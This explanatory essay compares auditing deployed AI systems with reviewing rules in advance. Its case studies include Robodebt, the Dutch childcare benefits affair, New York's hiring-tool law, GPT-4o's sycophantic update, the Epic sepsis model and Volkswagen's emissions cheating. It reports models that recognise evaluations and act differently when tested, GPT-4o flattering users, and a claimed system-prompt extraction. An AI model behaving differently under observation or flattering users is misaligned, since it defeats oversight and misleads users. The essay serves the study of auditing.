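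Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper way to detect that a model may have changed. Some services report the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next words. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities, which cost about 14 cents a year per model. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

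This method can detect a single step of further training, but it can't show what changed or whether the change matters. It also works only on services that report probabilities, as 23% of those available through one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for checks that use similarly few tokens but need only ordinary access. It makes sense to run a check of this kind continuously, follow it with a behavioural test when it detects a change, and repeat the relevant part of the audit if the behaviour is different.

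### When is an updated system still the same system?

Once an auditor knows that a system has changed, someone has to decide whether the old findings still apply. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, that depends on whether the change is a *substantial modification*, meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 says that a system modified in this way should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment.

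If the housing supplier adds an unplanned automatic stop after fourteen days, this probably qualifies because it undermines the human oversight that the Act requires. Monthly retraining that the supplier described in the first assessment would not qualify.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, compares this rule with a philosophical account of what makes an artefact the same thing over time. On this account, an AI system stays the same if it keeps its function, keeps the commitments that define its proper working (such as accuracy and fairness), and meets those commitments to the same degree. In Ferrario's example, software sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for a month and adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining decisions. The provider insists that it is the same system because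 its accuracy is stable. Under Ferrario's criterion, it is probably a new one, unless the provider had specified the changes beforehand.

The criterion is useful because stable accuracy alone doesn't settle the question. But it is very strict, since a system that became slightly more reliable would no longer count as the same. It also requires an overall measure of trustworthiness, which nobody has standardised. Ferrario offers it as a conceptual aid, not a tested procedure.

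Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose twelve cities buy the housing software and each configures it differently. If an auditor finds unlawful stops in one city, the Act doesn't specify whether the finding applies to the other eleven. The auditor can still consider each claim separately. A fault in shared code probably affects every city, but how caseworkers behave in one city is little evidence of how they behave in another.

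Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with specific triggers. A large shift in capabilities would require a full new evaluation, measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could tune its model to stay within them on the chosen tests.

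### Is the tested system the one people use?

An operator can also give the auditor one system and its customers another. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a language model provider can advertise one model but, intentionally or not, serve users another, such as a smaller and cheaper one from the same family.

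Model substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that nobody can detect it from a single response, and that honest providers also differ in settings such as how much randomness they allow. Its method relies on the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model.

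An auditor who announces a test gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title as the behavioural-shift study, Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that a regulator pose as an ordinary customer and keep testing after the system is on the market. Contracts can hinder such testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine large model providers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. The two researchers propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

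They also found that none of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. Customers therefore have to trust them, though this doesn't mean that any of them cheats. The hosting company Replicate shows that verification is technically possible, at least for the models it hosts. It identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can confirm that the version in service is identical to the tested one.

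Even when the operator is honest, the model may recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like roughly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

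This *evaluation awareness* matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them, which changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations can make a model behave more safely even when its reasoning never mentions a test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

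*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, shows how hard it is to measure whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% otherwise. But blatantly dangerous tasks might cause both more suspicion and more caution, so the difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. Suspicion could therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it would be in real use.

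Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Even 299 clean test answers would be very poor evidence of how that model behaves in use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of simulated conversations built from real ones. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

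An auditor who poses as a customer prevents the operator from preparing, but the model can still detect a test if the prompts look like one. Records of live use avoid both problems if the operator hands over all of them. The housing auditor could check whether the city's log is complete by collecting letters about stopped payments directly from a random group of tenants and looking for each stop in the log.

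## What happens when the system is checked but the rule was never properly reviewed?

Even with a complete log, the housing auditor would certify software that obeys a faulty clause. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and New York City have been in a similar position, at least in part. In all three places, people had read the rules before they took effect. In Australia and the Netherlands, a reviewer found the central fault, but the government went ahead.

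### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government sent debt notices to people who had received welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and covered payments as far back as 2010. It used simple automation, without machine learning, to compare the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two didn't match, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

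Averaging income produces errors because Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, and that a recipient can earn $200 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. A woman works for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives the full benefit.

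| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Debt, if she received $7,800 | $0 | $5,200 |

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,200. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who is on benefit all year and conceals two fortnights of work at $1,300 each is overpaid $1,100. Spread over the year, the hidden $2,600 comes to only $100 a fortnight, which is below the $200 allowance, so the program calculates no debt.

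Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who reported to the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have these, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A recipient could correct the average with payslips, but might have to find them from a job that ended five years earlier.

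An auditor who recalculated a sample of debts to check the program against its design would have got the same numbers and found no deviation, because the fault was in the design. The scheme's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law, according to a summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of the public inquiry that ended in July 2023. In the preface, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called this use of averaging a "patently unreliable methodology".

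Lawyers had found the problem before the scheme began. LSJ, the journal of a state law society, reports that the Department of Human Services outlined the scheme's essential features in a June 2014 minute and did not identify legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice and learned in late 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. The Minister for Social Services proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015.

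Later checks did not stop the automated debt scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it and published a report in April 2017 that did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. According to Lawyers Weekly, Social Services had assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, relying on another legal opinion it had obtained, which accepted averaging as a "last resort" without citing any legislation or case law. Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. In 2019 Human Services dropped a debt that a Melbourne woman had challenged, which avoided a court ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).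 The Federal Court ruled against the scheme later in 2019.

Estimates of the harm depend on what people count. Mortgage Business reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported only the money people had paid, more than $750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. Some people also faced penalties. Internal legal advice seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report a change in income. Self-Employed Australia quotes Holmes as calling this "an extraordinary assumption". On that assumption, the woman in the example would have looked dishonest as well as indebted. Mothers testified at the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

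Several of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations concern the review of proposals before adoption. It recommended that when a new proposal includes legal advice on whether the law must change, the proposal state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees with it. It also wanted the two departments to document the basis for their assumptions when planning measures like Robodebt. These steps would have made it harder for one department to keep the 2014 advice to itself, although ministers could still have ignored it.

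### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays working parents a childcare allowance, which 656,000 parents received in 2019. Parents received advances and later had to show that they had paid the full cost, including their own contribution. From about 2009, the tax authority checked this more systematically. If parents could not account for part of the cost, it could demand the whole year's advance back. One parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

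This "all-or-nothing" rule came from the tax authority's strict reading of the Childcare Act, though people often describe it as part of the law. The Act did not specify what should happen when parents had paid only some of the costs. The judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the strict reading from 2011 until October 2019.

The Council of State also has an advisory division, which reviews bills before parliament debates them. In its advice on the general law governing such allowances, this division had warned that a scheme handling this many claims needed a *hardship clause*, which lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be unfair. The government did not follow the advice, and parliament voted down amendments that would have had the same effect. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the judicial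 division's report on its own conduct, lists the deliberate omission of a hardship clause among the division's reasons for accepting the strict reading, a reading that led to the harsh results the advisers had wanted to prevent.

The judges caught some deviations from the rules but continued to uphold the harshest rule. In 2017 they ruled that the tax authority had broken its own rules on suspending payments when it abruptly stopped paying parents who used one childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 of these families the same year. According to the Raad van State, the judicial division probably did not feel at first that this criticism applied to it, because it had sided with the parents in those cases.

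A lower court in Rotterdam had already been reducing repayments so that they were proportionate to the amount parents could not prove. It wrote to the judicial division, which discussed the letter in February 2014 but never replied. The higher court did not reinterpret the same legislation until October 2019. In one case it decided that month, parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174 of it. Under the old interpretation they stood to lose the whole year's allowance, but under the new one the tax authority had to weigh the size of the shortfall against the consequences of repayment. Parliament later added a hardship clause.

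The judicial division apologised and concluded that it could and should have changed its position earlier, and that it had failed to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. It found several reasons for the delay but did not treat them as excuses. Judges worried about consistency between cases, and some found it hard to raise objections internally. They also saw little of how the authority collected debts, because a different court handled disputes about collection. From 2015 they helped to settle about a hundred cases, which gave those parents an acceptable result but made a general solution seem less urgent.

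The tax authority also used a self-learning risk-selection model to choose applications for officials to check by hand, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced who was checked, and the separate recovery rule determined how much parents had to repay after a failed check. Parents with small gaps in their records would therefore still have had to repay everything if the tax authority had removed nationality from the model, and the model could still have selected people unfairly even if parliament had included a hardship clause in 2005.

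A later report from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, also treats faults in legislation separately from unlawful conduct by the benefits office. One section covers heavier penalties for benefit violations that parliament adopted despite critical advice from the Council of State, so the ignored warning about a hardship clause was not an isolated case.

### New York City's hiring law

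In the first two cases the government ran the system, but New York City regulates systems that employers use. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law took effect in July 2023.

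The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them, using an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*.

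Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain some of the gap. But an employer that found the same ratio among thousands of applicants could publish the result and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

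The prescribed calculation can also miss bias. The auditor in the first example leaves out 250 people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and the rest left the white selection rate unchanged, the ratio would fall from 0.84 to below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 published bias audits that could be found up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule.

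They also found that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two shares are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

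### Who decides whether the law applies?

An employer needs an audit only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's final rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. It wouldn't need one if it weighted all three equally and never used the score to overrule the others, even with the same software and applicants.

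The city did review this text. It published two drafts of the rule, held hearings on both, and made changes after each round of comments. But Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool. Consultation can help critics fix a rule, but it can also let interested parties introduce faults.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey said the law did not apply to them.

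The roughly 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily all break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding an unfavourable result. Of the 391 employers, 124 were not advertising any jobs in New York City at the time. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

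The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had reasons to publish selectively, because a low ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law also gave auditors much discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

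In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible for the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

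The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because the law makes that evidence very hard to collect.

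Better enforcement would not fix the definition. The 32 companies had all already published audits, so checking those audits more carefully would not reveal a company that had exempted itself. An inspector could ask such a company how it weights its criteria, but if it truthfully answered "equally", there would be no violation to report.

Unlike in the other two cases, the number of victims here is unknown. *Null Compliance* could not establish whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it, or only made it harder to monitor. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois chose a more direct rule. Amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

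### Would a better auditor have caught these faults?

A critic could object that these are examples of narrow auditing rather than missing review, because a good auditor would have compared Robodebt with social security law instead of the department's own design and found the fault. Auditors can use a law as their baseline, though many use narrower documents, such as AI developers' own safety frameworks.

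The usual reply is that an auditor who does this is reviewing the rule, but only after people have been harmed. That is mostly true of Robodebt. Its design did not match the statute, and lawyers found this in 2014 without a working program. An auditor could have found the same fault in 2017, but many people would already have received debt notices.

A late review can still prevent a lot of harm. Robodebt began as a pilot, and an auditor who challenged averaging at that stage could have spared most of the people affected. Even in April 2017, the scheme had more than two years left to run. The Ombudsman's investigation also shows that the auditor has to interpret the law independently, because an auditor who accepts the department's opinion of what is lawful is in effect checking the department against its own documents.

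The table shows how the result depends on the auditor's baseline.

| Case | Checked against the system's design or policy | Checked against the law |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Conforms | Unlawful |
| Dutch all-or-nothing recovery | Conforms | Conforms until October 2019, as the highest court read the law |
| Dutch risk-selection model | Conforms, if the design included nationality | Unlawful |
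| Hiring tool weighted equally with other criteria | Conforms | Outside Local Law 144, but may break discrimination law |

The Dutch recovery rule is a problem for the objection. For eight years, an auditor who checked the tax authority's demands against the law, as the highest court interpreted it, would have found them correct. To call them wrong, the auditor would have had to argue that the court had misread the legislation or that the legislation was unjust. Even the judges in Rotterdam, who disagreed with that court, could not change its position.

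The reply fails for hiring tools. Discrimination law already applies to employers, so an auditor who checks a tool's results against it is not reviewing a draft rule late. Reading the tool's specification might not have revealed the problem earlier, either. A tool that never receives an applicant's sex or ethnicity can still reject one group far more often than another, and this may become visible only when someone counts the people it has selected. The Dutch risk model is an intermediate case. A reader could have objected to nationality as soon as it appeared on the list of indicators, but would have needed records of the model's selections to see how much difference it made.

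## What happens when the rule is reviewed but the running system is not checked?

Counting the people a tool selects can reveal a fault that nobody could have found by reading its specification. Evidence from systems in use was also decisive in three cases where the written requirement was sound, or nearly so, but the system didn't meet it. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, although the company's Model Spec forbade this. A model that US hospitals used to predict sepsis was much less accurate than its developer had stated. Volkswagen's diesel cars met pollution limits in the laboratory but far exceeded them on the road.

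### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (11 April 2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It requires the model to give the same facts however a user phrases a question, and to criticise a user's work constructively. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. An answer that praises the poem without mentioning this counts as a violation. A tester could easily have turned the section into test prompts.

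Two weeks later, on 24 and 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding good answers, and agreement with the Model Spec is only one of several things it rewards. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

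The company had checked the model in several ways before release.

| Check before release | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
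| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | None in the release process |

The user trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers came closer to identifying the problem. They noticed that something was off, although they didn't name sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

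OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the prompt change. The earlier prompt supposedly included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If so, the instruction may have made the problem worse, but the claim comes from a post on X.

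So OpenAI did check the running system, though informally, and the fault lasted days instead of years. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-access phase for some releases, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

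Outsiders still had little information. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed more about its behaviour evaluations only much later, and they see this delay as a reason for third-party audits. OpenAI published its suite of tests for the whole Model Spec eleven months after the update.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

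Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and two without it score 6 and 2, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly and gets only the pair of 4 and 6 wrong, so the AUC is 0.75.

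*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the score the hospital used to trigger alerts, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

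### Was the accuracy figure wrong?

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities.

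The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the score can rise, and the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already suspected. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre.

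| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient leaves | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The same model at the same hospital could therefore look excellent or slightly worse than guessing. Early scores are also based on fewer test results, so the doctors' actions may not explain the whole drop. But a hospital buys the model to warn doctors before they act, and the last row comes closest to that use.

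The Epic case was partly a fault in the specification. The goal of early warning was sound, but the stated accuracy measured something easier than early warning. An auditor who accepted Epic's definition might have found a much smaller deviation, or none.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They applied one definition of sepsis at four health systems, where the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

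That study mainly tested a second version, which Epic released in 2022 and hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits, this time close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. The results also exclude patients who had no blood count when they met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

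Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen case involves an older technology than AI, but it is unusually well documented, and the company's intent is not in doubt. US regulators limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, to about 0.043 grams per kilometre for cars of this class. To certify a model, a laboratory ran the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds and measured its exhaust.

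For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers.

| Car | Laboratory result (limit 0.043 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
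| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but West Virginia University, where the researchers worked, identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

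Measurement error could not explain gaps this large. When the researchers ran car B on rollers with both sets of instruments, the nitrogen oxide readings differed by less than 20%. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones.

Thompson and colleagues still did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst or inject too little of the fluid that neutralises the pollutants. They also limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

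The real explanation took more than eighteen months to emerge. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017), the cars' software recognised the test's published sequence of speeds and ran the emissions controls properly only then. On the road it cut them back, and emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, beginning with the 2009 model year. When regulators asked about the road results, employees supplied data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems.

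In 2014, engineers improved the deception by adding a function that used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test. They installed it in existing cars through a software update. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Later that month, the agency added screening for software that cheats emissions tests to its compliance checks (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*). It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion in civil settlements and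 to test its cars on the road with portable instruments.

This rule was imperfect too. Even in 2017, the United States had no standards for testing such cars on the road, according to Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). A careful reviewer could have objected that a predictable laboratory test makes cheating easy. But the law already banned software that evades the standards, so Volkswagen's cars broke the rule as written.

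### Three causes of deviation

A system can fail to meet a sound requirement because nobody tested the relevant property, because the setting changed after the test, or because somebody hid the failure. An auditor needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was an *untested property*. It was present before release, and OpenAI could have detected it with a suitable internal test. The remedy is to add the missing test, and a specification helps because its headings serve as a checklist of what to test.

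Part of the problem with the Epic model was a *change of setting*. Its accuracy depended on how ill a hospital's patients were and how its doctors worked, so a result from one hospital was weak evidence about the next. Adding more patients from the original hospitals would have made the first figure more precise, but it still would not have applied elsewhere. The remedy is to test again in each new setting. The model's ability to warn doctors before they acted was also untested, because its stated accuracy did not measure this.

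Volkswagen deliberately concealed its cars' emissions. The cars ran cleaner when driven at the official test's published speeds, which should not by themselves have reduced emissions. An auditor who suspects concealment can repeat the official test with a change that should make no difference, such as a slightly different order of speeds. If emissions jump, the system is probably responding to the test itself. An AI model that recognises evaluations could show the same pattern even if its developer did not intend it, so auditors need internal records and witnesses to prove intent.

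A large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove concealment, either. Car C emitted ten times the limit on the mountain route, but steep roads put more load on an engine, and nothing in the study indicates that the car was detecting tests. If the researchers had driven all three cars only in the mountains, car C's results might have looked much like the Volkswagens'.

### Would better testing before release have been enough?

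One could argue that thorough testing before deployment would have caught all these failures and left an auditor nothing to find. This is largely true of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test from the examples in its own Model Spec, and its expert testers had already sensed a problem.

Still, a test protects users only if a bad result can stop the release, and OpenAI had overruled the warning it did receive. The company also admits its evaluations will not catch everything. It learned from the episode how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not made a primary focus. A tester who doesn't know how people use a model can easily leave out the conversations where flattery does the most harm.

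The argument is weaker for the sepsis model. Epic could have counted only the scores from before treatment, which would probably have revealed much of the weakness. But it could not have measured accuracy at hundreds of hospitals it had not studied. A hospital can measure the model's accuracy on its own patients by running it for a few months without sending alerts and comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. This tests the model before that hospital deploys it, although Epic's product is already in use elsewhere.

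Even a good local result can go out of date. Once alerts begin, doctors may order tests and antibiotics at different times, which changes the data the model receives. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

Repeating the laboratory test on Volkswagen's cars would only have produced more passes. A road test before sale would probably have exposed the original software, which recognised only the standard laboratory cycles. But a test before sale covers only the software installed at the time, and Volkswagen changed the software in cars that people already owned. To catch such changes, a regulator has to borrow cars from ordinary drivers and test them again after each update.

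## Could either check replace the other?

Neither check can replace the other. An audit can show that an AI system breaks a rule, but not whether the rule is a good one, just as a road test can show that a car exceeds the emissions limit but not whether regulators chose the right limit. Reviewing a rule before it takes effect can't show whether deployed systems will follow it. How much a government loses by paying for only one check depends on how often rules are faulty, how often systems break them, and how many of these problems each check removes.

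The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of rules are faulty and 15% of systems deviate from their rules, independently of each other. Review removes 70% of the faults, leaving 3% of rules faulty. Auditing removes 80% of the deviations, leaving 3% of systems deviating. Without either check, the chance that a rule and its system are both free of problems is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the chance of at least one problem is 23.5%. The middle column shows the same calculation for other combinations of checks.

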